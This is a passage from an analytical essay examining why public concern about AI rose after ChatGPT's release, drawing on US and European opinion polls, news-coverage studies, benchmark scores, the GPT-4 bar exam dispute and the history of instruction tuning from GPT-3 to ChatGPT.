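Fear also didn't grow most among the people who had heard the most about AI. In 2023, 45% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, more than in the population as a whole, but the share worried about human existence was only 4 points higher than in 2015 (46% against 42%). It was 12 points higher both among people aged 35 to 54 and among those 55 and over. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures mean little, but they give little sign that people's worry rose in proportion to what they had learned about ChatGPT.

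The larger problem is that the two polls were taken almost eight years apart, so the fear could have grown after AlphaGo, after GPT-3, or gradually over the whole period. The January poll shows that it had grown before GPT-4, but we can't tell from that whether ChatGPT was the reason.

### Which polls can be compared

There are many other polls. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers 45 surveys that the group considers high quality. The list first appeared on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, but most of its entries date from 2023. It includes a 2017 poll by the firm Morning Consult and a survey of Americans that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) conducted in 2018 and published in 2019. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, ran a poll in April 2023 to test whether recent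 YouGov results would hold up under different wording. The table adds the British Science Association's survey, which appeared around the time of the AlphaGo match.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | 30 March–2 April 2015 | 1,005 US adults | Worried that AI could threaten human existence? | 44% very or somewhat |
| British Science Association | Early 2016 | British public | Will AI destroy humanity? | 36% feared so |
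| Morning Consult | 2017 | 2,200 Americans | Is AI humanity's greatest existential threat? | 50% agreed |
| GovAI | 2018 | 2,000 US adults | How would machines that match people at almost all paid work turn out? | 34% badly, including 12% extremely badly |
| Pew Research Center | November 2021 | 10,260 US adults | More concerned or excited about AI in daily life? | 37% more concerned |
| Pew Research Center | December 2022 | About 11,000 US adults | Same question | 38% more concerned |
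| Monmouth University | 26–30 January 2023 | 805 US adults | Same question as in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat |
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 Americans | Concerned that AI could end the human race? | 46% concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | How much do you worry about AI in daily life? | 28% a fair amount or more |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | 4,415 Americans | Concerned about the increased use of AI? | 68% concerned |
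| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | Same people | Could AI's uncontrollable effects risk humankind's future? | 61% agreed |
| Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 US adults | Same question as in 2021 | 52% more concerned |

Most of the swings in the last column probably come from differences in question wording rather than changes in public opinion, so the figures don't form a single series. Fear of extinction was 44% in 2015, then 36%, 50%, 55%, 46% and 61%.

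The British figure, for instance, comes from a different country and counts people who feared that AI would destroy humanity, while the Monmouth figure includes people who were only somewhat worried that it could. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, half of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Fear of AI can't have collapsed between the two polls, since nearly all the other evidence suggests it grew. The results differ because it is much easier to agree with a frightening statement than to rank AI above nuclear war, climate change and asteroids.

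Polls taken close together can differ just as much. In January 2023, 9% of Monmouth's sample expected AI to do more good than harm, and in April 48% of Rethink Priorities' sample did. Rethink Priorities couldn't fully explain the gap, but pointed out that Monmouth had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may bring hostile robots to mind. Rethink Priorities also gave people more levels of good and harm to choose from, and recruited them online instead of by phone.

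Estimates of the probability of extinction vary even more. In a March 2023 Public First poll that offered six options, the median American put the risk over the next hundred years at 1%, according to AI Impacts. In a Rethink Priorities poll that June, the median for extinction by 2100 was 15%. Respondents in both polls presumably formed their opinions on the spot.

Polls can measure a change in concern only if the same pollster asked the same question more than once. Pew and Monmouth were among the few that did so both before and after ChatGPT's launch. GovAI found that 83% of Americans agreed in 2018 that AI requires careful management. In early 2023 the figure was 91%, but it came from partial results that also included Europeans.

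YouGov asked Americans about AI text generation only after ChatGPT's launch. In January 2023, 13% thought it was good for society and 36% thought it was bad. In May, the figures were 19% and 34%. Opinion of text generators thus improved slightly while concern about AI in general was probably rising.

### Worry in daily life and worry about extinction

The Reuters/Ipsos figures suggest that around two-thirds of Americans were worried in May 2023, while the Rethink Priorities figures suggest about a quarter. Both can be right because they measure different things. Someone can be concerned about AI when a pollster asks but rarely think about it otherwise.

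YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned, and 28% somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities argued that such an answer could express how likely people thought extinction was, how bad they thought it would be, or how anxious they felt, so it asked about likelihood and worry separately. When asked about their daily lives, 72% of people said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for within fifty years.

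Nor was fear of extinction the main thing behind everyday worry. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry, and this mattered more than whether they thought extinction was likely or whether they expected AI to become more intelligent than people. The researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity. (They also admit that a question about good and harm may simply capture every kind of complaint at once.)

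Pew's question is also about daily life, so the 14-point change is evidence that Americans came to feel worse about AI as part of ordinary life, but it isn't direct evidence about fear of extinction. Monmouth's is the only repeated measure of that fear that began before ChatGPT, and its second reading came in January 2023, too early to register anything that happened in the spring. So it isn't known whether fear of extinction grew along with general concern between February and August. The polls from those months show that a great many people would express that fear if asked, but they can't show an increase without a matching earlier poll.

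### Switzerland and the Netherlands

The European evidence seems contradictory at first. People in Switzerland became less willing to accept AI after ChatGPT's release, but researchers who looked for signs of panic in the Netherlands found none.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 with a survey of a different sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both groups judged whether AI should make seven kinds of decision: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing applicants for a job interview, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. Across all seven, the share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from just under 24% to 30%. The share that wanted humans to decide without even advice from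 AI rose from 18% to about 26%.

Strong opposition grew more than total opposition, which rose only about five points, from 47% to 52%, because answers of "rather not acceptable" fell slightly. University graduates kept roughly the same views, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, but men's did so only for loans.

None of these decisions has much to do with a chatbot. In defining AI, the researchers mentioned voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and told respondents to disregard machines that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. If respondents followed the instruction, fear of a robot uprising can't explain the result. By the second survey, 96% of them had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, and they seem to have become warier of AI even in areas where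 ChatGPT wasn't used. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news about chatbots' mistakes and biases contributed, but they didn't test this, and other things could have changed people's minds over those 17 months.

The Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), questioned the same members of an online panel about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 usable respondents and ending with 750. A moral panic, in the sociological sense the paper uses, is a short period in which a society becomes intensely hostile to something and exaggerates the threat it poses. Awareness of ChatGPT certainly rose fast enough for one, from 56% of respondents in the first round to 88% by the autumn.

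Dutch respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rated its effect on society from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The averages were 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn. All four are a little below the midpoint of 4, so these respondents were mildly negative about ChatGPT throughout, and their average rating was almost the same in the autumn as at the start of the year.

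Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend toward more positive views, which is better described as a recovery from a dip. Their statistical model predicts each answer partly from the same person's previous answer, so the first round can serve only as a starting point and the trend begins in March and April, when opinion was at its lowest. Expectations of how much ChatGPT would change society followed a similar pattern in the opposite direction, rising from 4.83 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale between the first two rounds and then falling slightly.

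The Swiss and Dutch results are compatible, mainly because the surveys started at different times. The Swiss study has a measurement from before ChatGPT existed, while the earliest Dutch one is from two months after the launch. If opinions of AI had worsened by then, the Dutch study would have missed the change. People can also view AI in general differently from ChatGPT. Someone who finds a chatbot handy for writing letters can still object to a computer deciding who gets a loan, and may object more strongly after seeing the chatbot invent facts. The American polls show the same split, with general concern rising while opinions of text generators improved a little.

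Firm opposition can rise by six points, or general concern by even 14, without anything a sociologist would call a moral panic. The lack of a panic in the Netherlands therefore isn't evidence that concern stayed flat there.

### Narrowing down the dates

Pew's figures show that general concern rose between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. That period includes the months when ChatGPT was spreading fastest, the release of GPT-4 on 14 March, and the experts' warnings that spring, so it matters a great deal whether the rise can be dated more precisely.

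Most of the rise seems to have come after January. The Monmouth poll from the end of that month is the closest thing to a measure of general concern in the months before August, and it found views on overall harm, jobs and quality of life no worse than in 2015. If Americans had already become as worried as they were in August, at least one of these answers would probably have worsened. The inference is fairly weak because it compares different questions from two pollsters, and a poll of 805 people could miss a change of several points.

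Monmouth's higher figure for extinction is the only sign of a rise by February, and it is inconclusive because of the eight-year gap between polls. The Dutch averages add a little evidence. Their low point, in March and April 2023, coincides with GPT-4 and the first warnings, but that survey round also included many people who had just heard of ChatGPT and might have been more skeptical than those who had found it early.

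According to AI Impacts, Rethink Priorities repeated its question about daily worry in June. Between April and June, the share of people who worried at least a fair amount rose from 29% to 32% (adding up the rounded answers), and the share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%. If general concern rose by 14 points within eight months, a rise of about three points in two months is to be expected, but a difference that small between two online samples may also be noise.

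The dates rule out an immediate shock. ChatGPT had a million users by early December, but Pew's respondents were no more concerned than before. Either concern grew gradually as people used the chatbot, read about it and talked to others, or a later event caused the rise.

### How news coverage changed

News about AI increased sharply in the same months. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected headlines about AI from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They found 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 in the six months after. The number grew every month, from 44 in November to 446 in May.

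The tone of headlines changed much less than the number of headlines. Sanguinetti and Palomo scored each headline on an index of "AI anxiety" built from nine features, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether it does something human, and whether the headline mentions danger or the future. The index rose by 10.59% overall, but it fell by 6.82% in the national papers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones before and after ChatGPT's launch, though the negative share grew.

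The regional figure probably exaggerates the change. The study gives separate results for four of the five regional papers, and the index rose by less than 61% at each of them. The fifth, *Ouest France*, published few headlines about AI. Part of the increase must therefore come from a change in the mix of papers. Before ChatGPT, a large share of the regional headlines came from *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the least anxious headlines of all ten papers. Afterward, papers that had barely covered AI began to cover it more. The index is also rather rough. It counts easy reading, pronouns and a lack of names as signs of anxiety, but these may just be signs of a headline written to attract clicks.

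A larger study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), found a clearer change. The researchers gathered 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The researchers then used software to label the types of situation, known in linguistics as frames, that each sentence about AI describes. For example, a sentence in which somebody warns somebody of something contains a "Warning" frame.

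The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and "Warning" became three times as common. Some of the increase in articles with such frames may be due to the average article mentioning AI a third more often, which gave it more chances to include one. But danger-related frames also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, a measure that doesn't depend on how often an article mentions AI.

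Two people also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger, rather than a protection against it or something neutral, rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Many of the new sentences were about fraud and cheating, but vague references to the risks of AI also roughly doubled.

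Someone who read the news as usual would have come across far more alarming stories about AI in 2023, mostly because there were far more stories about AI. In this sample, about 50 articles a month mentioned danger before ChatGPT and about 377 did after, more than seven times as many. If only the volume had grown and the tone had stayed the same, about 317 articles a month would have mentioned danger.

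The coverage didn't necessarily make people worried. The Dutch study is one of the few to link what people read with what they thought. Dubèl and colleagues matched each person's usual news sources with what those sources had published about ChatGPT in the previous four weeks. People exposed to more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed, but exposure to negative coverage had no measurable effect on their opinion of it. The measure is crude because nobody knows which articles people read, and Dutch coverage became more neutral over the year, so there was less negative news to react to. Still, the finding fits the American pattern, in which there is no simple relationship between how much people hear about AI and how much they worry about it.

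### Whether the alarm was old or never came

Some might object that there is little to explain, either because people were afraid of AI long before ChatGPT or because they never became very afraid.

Many Americans were already worried about AI before ChatGPT. In spring 2015, before AlphaGo, GPT-3 or ChatGPT, 44% were worried that it could threaten human existence. Monmouth University also cites a 1987 poll in which 39% thought AI would do more harm than good. That figure was 42% in 2015 and 41% in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Optimism did decline, with the share who expected more good than harm falling from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015. A single high figure from 2023 is therefore not proof that ChatGPT frightened people.

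Pew's measure of concern showed no noticeable increase between November 2021 and December 2022, then jumped. If concern had been climbing steadily since AlphaGo, regardless of ChatGPT, it should have risen noticeably during that period too. This doesn't prove that nothing similar happened in 2016 or 2020, since Pew's series didn't exist yet and no comparable polls were taken as close to either event. Concern might have risen after AlphaGo and faded within months, between surveys. But AlphaGo can't have caused a large, lasting increase in the belief that AI does more harm than good, because Monmouth's results from before AlphaGo and after ChatGPT are almost the same.

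The public was not in a panic, and the second form of the objection is correct on that point. Most Americans seldom worried about AI in daily life, the Dutch stayed mildly negative, and very few people ranked AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Yet the rise in concern was large, lasted for years, and reached both people who had heard a lot about AI and those who had heard only a little. By August 2023, more Americans were mostly concerned than mostly excited in every major demographic group, including adults under 30 (42% to 17%).

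It is less clear whether the public's reaction amounts to alarm, which also involves a call for action. In April 2023, 70% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that a federal agency should regulate AI as the government regulates drugs, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research. But large majorities had already endorsed regulation in earlier polls. In a Harris poll for the research organization MITRE in November 2022, 82% said that AI should be regulated, and in a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 71% supported national regulation. Support was already so high that ChatGPT could hardly have raised it. Agreeing with a pollster's proposal also requires nothing further of respondents and is different from demanding action. The people who drew the most attention for demanding action unprompted in spring 2023 were mainly researchers, executives and officials.

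## The view that the system was simply much better

ChatGPT could do far more than AlphaGo or GPT-3, and perhaps that is why people became alarmed. AlphaGo couldn't do anybody's office work, and GPT-3 was too unreliable to do much of it. People who stayed calm in 2016 and 2020 but worried in 2023 may simply have judged each system correctly, in which case their earlier calm needs no special explanation.

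Test scores fit this view. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-3's score comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The other two come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where "GPT-3.5" refers to the series that ChatGPT belonged to.

| Model | Year | MMLU score |
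|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |

Guessing would score 25%, so GPT-3 beat chance by 19 points, GPT-3.5 by 45 and GPT-4 by 61. These scores cover the same period as Pew's measure of concern, which stayed flat while GPT-3 was the best-known language model and rose by 14 points in the eight months that included GPT-4's release.

### How OpenAI got from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

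Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, traced the models' descent from OpenAI's documentation. There were four main changes:

1. OpenAI trained new models on computer code as well as ordinary text. One of them, code-davinci-002, learned from natural language and billions of lines of public source code, and it became the base of the whole GPT-3.5 series in 2022.
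2. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
3. People judged the model's own answers, and OpenAI adjusted the model to produce more of the kind they liked.
4. OpenAI added conversations to the training material, which turned a model that answered single requests into ChatGPT.

The first change is the hardest to assess, because the documentation doesn't specify how GPT-3.5's training differed from GPT-3's. Learning to write programs may have helped with other tasks that take several steps, but nobody outside the company could separate the effect of the code from that of additional training.

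Much more is known about how people's answers and judgments shaped the models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers for GPT-3 to imitate, which gave about 13,000 examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, a "reward model", to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last stage, InstructGPT answered another 31,000 requests. The reward model scored each answer, so no human had to read it, and the training procedure changed InstructGPT's parameters so that its later answers would score higher.

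This extra training took far less computing power than training GPT-3. Researchers measure training in petaflop/s-days, and one is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Teaching the largest InstructGPT to imitate the contractors took 4.9, and the final stage took 60. OpenAI argued in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that so little extra training could not have taught the model much that was new. It suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which users struggled to bring out.

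### One request, two answers

In one example, Ouyang and colleagues asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, including one about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods. InstructGPT, at the same size, wrote the story. Its frog jumps into a time machine and is soon hurrying past the inns of the ancient city.

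GPT-3's reply makes sense for a program that continues texts, because a page with one writing assignment often contains others. The assignments are in good French and stay close to the theme, so GPT-3 presumably had most of the ability it needed to write about the frog. A user without experience of such models would still have concluded that GPT-3 was useless.

The researchers chose requests that would show the difference, but they didn't pick out the best or worst answers. Another request was a question about some code, and GPT-3 responded with a list of multiple-choice options. The researchers noted that GPT-3 does answer that question about half the time, so it could often do the task, but not dependably.

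Ouyang and colleagues made a broader comparison, using requests from real users of OpenAI's API rather than chosen examples. Contractors compared the models' answers and preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers put worked examples before GPT-3's requests, so careful prompting closed less than half of the gap.

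"Better" here means preferred by a small group of contractors who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Contractors who had not helped produce the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned its trainers' tastes.

### What exams measured, and the dispute over the bar exam

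Instruction tuning made the models far more pleasant to use but did little to raise their test scores. Ye and colleagues ran six models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on 21 sets of language tasks, such as finding names in a text or judging whether a review is positive. OpenAI had added a reward-model stage to text-davinci-003, but it did only about as well on most tasks as text-davinci-002, which was trained without one. The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, also did about as well. On some tasks the code-trained base model beat all the models built from it, although the researchers tested it on only 100 samples from each set. OpenAI similarly found that the tuned and untuned versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in the exams it tried.

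A supporter of the ability view could fairly reply that these were the wrong tests, and that doing what someone asks is an ability too. About 57% of the requests in Ouyang and colleagues' data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for the classification and question-answering that standard tests measure. On user requests, raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time, a smaller margin than InstructGPT's over GPT-3. The two comparisons used different raters and requests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but instruction tuning may have made as much difference to users as a new generation of model did.

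The most publicized exam result was on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reported that text-davinci-003 had answered 50.3% of questions correctly on a complete practice version of the multiple-choice part. This was twice the score expected from guessing, and the model reached a passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. The paper predicted that a language model would soon pass the whole multiple-choice part. Three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers, on a simulated exam that included the essays. GPT-3.5 had scored 213.

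Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that this ranking, around the 90th percentile, was much too high. OpenAI had cited no source for it. He could approach it only by comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February, most of whom had failed it the previous July. He put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July test-takers and about the 62nd percentile of first-time test-takers. Among those who passed, it ranked slightly below the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted that the essay grading was sound. The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

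Martínez seems right that comparing GPT-4 with February examinees overstates its performance. His lower figures still show a very large improvement over GPT-3.5, which he himself called an impressive leap. The reported figure may have affected public concern more than the correct one. Hardly any newspaper readers could check how a law exam was graded, and they read in March 2023 that a machine had outscored nine out of ten aspiring lawyers.

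### Three meanings of "better"

The claim that alarm followed ability can mean three different things:

- The underlying models knew more and solved harder problems, whoever was using them.
- Ordinary people could get good results from them with a plain request.
- The results became good enough to use, so that a modest improvement suddenly made a large practical difference.

The claim about underlying ability fits the evidence least well. Google had models as strong as GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out. In OpenAI's own comparison, Google's U-PaLM scored 70.7% on MMLU, and Flan-PaLM, which Google had tuned to follow instructions, scored 75.2%. Google described both in papers in October 2022, but the public took no notice. After August 2023, models kept improving while Pew's measure of concern stayed about the same. Even the critic Gary Marcus acknowledged in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was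 cracked up to be* (2025) that language models had come a long way. People who already find AI worrying may not change their answer when it improves, but in that case ability can explain only the first rise in concern.

The claim about usefulness is more attractive, because systems often do become useful suddenly. A slight improvement can make a program much more useful to a student if its essays would now pass instead of fail. Teachers were among the first to react to ChatGPT, which by February 2023 had "sent schools into panic", according to an AFP report in The Star's *ChatGPT*.

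The problem with explaining the alarm by a threshold is that anyone can choose one afterward, just below whatever system caused the alarm. GPT-3 had already crossed some plausible thresholds in 2020, when its articles and blog posts passed for human work. GPT-3.5 remained well short of others. On the AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, it scored 4 out of 5 in US history but only 2 in both English language and English literature, where GPT-4 did no better.

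Marcus denies that ChatGPT was very useful. He told The New York Times in December 2022 that it made for "nifty" demonstrations but wasn't reliable, and three years later he wrote that the gap between how impressive something seems and how useful it is had never been greater. The early ChatGPT did have this weakness, but that only slightly weakens the ability view as an explanation of the alarm. People can be frightened by what a machine seems able to do, and a system that writes fluently but gets facts wrong gives them another reason to worry.

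The remaining claim, that ordinary people could finally draw out the ability, fits the technical history best. Ye and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 often gave no usable answer unless the request ended with a cue such as the word "Answer". By November 2022 people no longer needed such tricks. OpenAI achieved this by changing the model's parameters, so it was an improvement in the system, but it also gave ordinary people access to the ability.

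### The models that came before ChatGPT

Developers had been using tuned models for nearly two years when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI put an early InstructGPT into its API in January 2021 and made the tuned models the default there in January 2022. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) covered the change, with comments from leading OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike's example was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In OpenAI's own demonstration, GPT-3 had responded with more requests of the same kind, while InstructGPT began an explanation. Anyone who read about this could see what had changed, but no public alarm followed.

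OpenAI's staff saw ChatGPT as a small step. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus recalled that the company hadn't wanted to oversell it as a big fundamental advance. His colleague John Schulman said that standard tests showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "not a particularly interesting scientific advance".

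The response surprised Altman. In an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023, he called the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT an "incremental update" whose reception should have been predictable, and said he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated". In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he adds that the model behind ChatGPT had been in the API for about ten months before ChatGPT's release. He can't have meant exactly the same model, because text-davinci-003, one of ChatGPT's closest relatives, reached developers only a few days before ChatGPT did. He was probably thinking of slightly older models.

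These people all had reasons to play ChatGPT down. LeCun worked for a competitor. The fuller transcript in Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) shows Altman defending OpenAI's policy of releasing its technology gradually so that society could get used to it, and that policy looks better if each release is only a small advance. The independent results from Ye and colleagues support Schulman on the last few steps before ChatGPT, but not Altman on the overall change from GPT-3. MMLU doesn't support Altman either, since GPT-3.5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-3.

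Still, "incremental" accurately described how ChatGPT looked to Altman, who had seen every version between it and GPT-3. A developer with access to the API could have followed the same progress over two and a half years. Altman may have misjudged the effect on most other people, who went from no experience of a large language model to ChatGPT in one evening and so saw all the improvements since 2020 at once.

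Few people had tried the earlier models, which also weakens the test. Their quiet reception is what one would expect whether ability or access caused the later alarm. The technology's potential "was not apparent to the general public" until people could play with ChatGPT, according to The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* The reactions of developers who had access are a poor guide to how the public would have reacted, because these developers had applied for access and many hoped to make money from it. The earlier releases do show that a model of roughly this ability was not enough to alarm people who only heard about it.

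### Whether surprise was enough

Perhaps alarm depends on how far a system exceeds expectations. AlphaGo is a good test of this because it came about a decade sooner than many had expected, which seems to have been a bigger surprise than ChatGPT was. There was no comparable forecast for a chatbot, but there was one for school essays. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, weeks after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. On average they expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay that earned high grades and passed plagiarism checks by about 2026. GPT-3.5's AP history score suggests that it could more or less do this in late 2022, three or four years early.

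AlphaGo was a bigger surprise than ChatGPT but was followed by less lasting alarm in the West. One explanation is that it surprised only specialists. Most Americans had no expectation about when a computer would master Go, whereas everyone has some idea of how hard it is to write an essay.

Specialists could also discount AlphaGo's win because the program had needed far more practice than a person. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They noted in the questionnaire that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. The typical answer was nearly 18 years away, even though a machine had just won at Go.

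AI researchers' longer-term forecasts barely moved for years. In 2016 their combined estimate gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019, put human-level AI at 2060, and the estimate was still 2060 in 2022, two years after GPT-3. In 2023 it jumped to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). This looks like strong support for the ability view, since the people best placed to judge didn't change their forecasts after GPT-3 but did later. The evidence is weaker on AlphaGo, because the first survey came after the match and its answers may already have reflected any effect. The jump also followed both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it can't all be attributed to ChatGPT.

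### The argument from generality

AlphaGo's skill was also of no use outside Go. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh contrasted work on "very specialized tasks like playing Go" with work on building general-purpose intelligence. Progress at a specialized task concerns the people who do it. An accountant or a nurse could be impressed that AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol and have no reason to think it affected them. But they could ask ChatGPT about their own work, and the same program could write a student's essay and draft a lawyer's letter. If people become alarmed only when they feel they have something at stake, a general system can alarm almost everyone.

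Generality is the ability view's best explanation for why public alarm followed ChatGPT and not AlphaGo. It is a weaker explanation for why alarm didn't follow GPT-3, which was already a general system in 2020. But GPT-3's generality was hard to use. Someone who typed in a plain request might get three more requests back, so an ordinary person could use it for a much narrower range of things than a skilled one could. Instruction tuning made the wider range available to everybody. The argument from generality can therefore account for GPT-3, but only if we add that people must be able to use the generality themselves.

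South Korea is an exception in the other direction, since people there became alarmed about a program that only played Go. Many seem to have taken AlphaGo's win as a sign of what machines in general would do to them, even though AlphaGo could do none of it. A general system makes that conclusion easier to reach but evidently isn't necessary.

If people worried because a general system could do their work, fear for jobs should have been among the first fears to grow. Monmouth's polls found it practically no higher in January 2023 than in 2015. But it was already high in 2015, and many respondents had heard of ChatGPT without using it, so this isn't decisive evidence against the argument. The Swiss surveys fit the argument better. People who became warier of letting AI grant loans or release prisoners may have taken a chatbot that could talk about anything as evidence about all kinds of AI.

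## The view that free access and conversation made the difference

ChatGPT let people ask a large language model their own questions, for free and in plain language. On this view, the alarm came mainly from that direct experience, and less from OpenAI's improvements to the model since GPT-3.

The view combines two mechanisms, access and conversation. Access means that people saw for themselves what they had previously only read about. Conversation means that the system answered in turn, so that using it took no special skill, and that it may have struck people as having a mind. A product can offer either without the other. When OpenAI dropped GPT-3's waiting list in November 2021, many more people could get at a model that still only continued texts, and the public hardly noticed. This counts a little against access alone, though GPT-3 was still a developers' tool that few other people had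 any reason to open. (Free chatbots had also existed for years without causing much alarm, but most of them were far weaker.)

### Seeing for oneself

In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) argued that access mattered by comparing ChatGPT with earlier products. Web browsers existed by 1990, but most people discovered the internet through Netscape Navigator in 1994, and MP3 players existed before the iPod came out in 2001. ChatGPT likewise turned an existing technology into something "your great-aunt Edna knows how to use".

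Jan Leike, one of ChatGPT's makers, gave a similar explanation in interviews that MIT Technology Review published in March 2023. He said that ChatGPT, unlike earlier models, talked in dialogue, was "easily accessible in a chat interface" and tried to be helpful, and he thought people were noticing these changes.

But Leike also admitted that the team didn't know why ChatGPT had spread so widely. John Schulman had expected people to find it intuitive, but not that it would become so popular with the public. Liam Fedus had thought it was unlikely to succeed because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. According to a report quoted by Willison, many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, suggested that the team had spent so much time with these models that it forgot how surprising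 they could be to everyone else.

The team's surprise at ChatGPT's popularity is some evidence that access made the difference. Like Altman, its members had been able to use such models for years, so public access was the change they were most likely to overlook. But popularity isn't the same as concern. Kahn's comparisons have the same weakness, since the iPod became popular without causing similar alarm.

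The view is therefore incomplete without a reason why trying ChatGPT would worry people. The most convincing one is that people could test its abilities themselves, which made them harder to doubt. Readers of GPT-3's essay in The Guardian could not check how much of it was owed to the editors. In December 2022, a skeptical teacher could type that week's assignment into ChatGPT and read the result. Because the teacher had chosen the question and knew the subject, the answer was much harder to dismiss as a selected example.

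If people became worried by trying ChatGPT, many of them should have worried about their own work, because that was what they could best test it on. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* gives evidence against this. In July 2023, among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 56% thought chatbots would have a major impact on software engineers over the next 20 years, and 52% thought so for journalists, but only 19% of those with jobs expected a major impact on their own. The figure was 37% among people who worked in information and technology, who had probably tried ChatGPT more than most. Overall, these answers look more like those of people who had heard about ChatGPT than of people who had tested it on their own jobs.

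### A machine that answers back

Conversation made ChatGPT easier to use because users could point out a wrong answer and ask for another, instead of rewording the whole request as they had to with GPT-3. Schulman told MIT Technology Review that the model was better at inferring what users meant, and that they could get what they wanted by "going back and forth". This helps to explain why so many people used ChatGPT, but not why they would fear it rather than like it.

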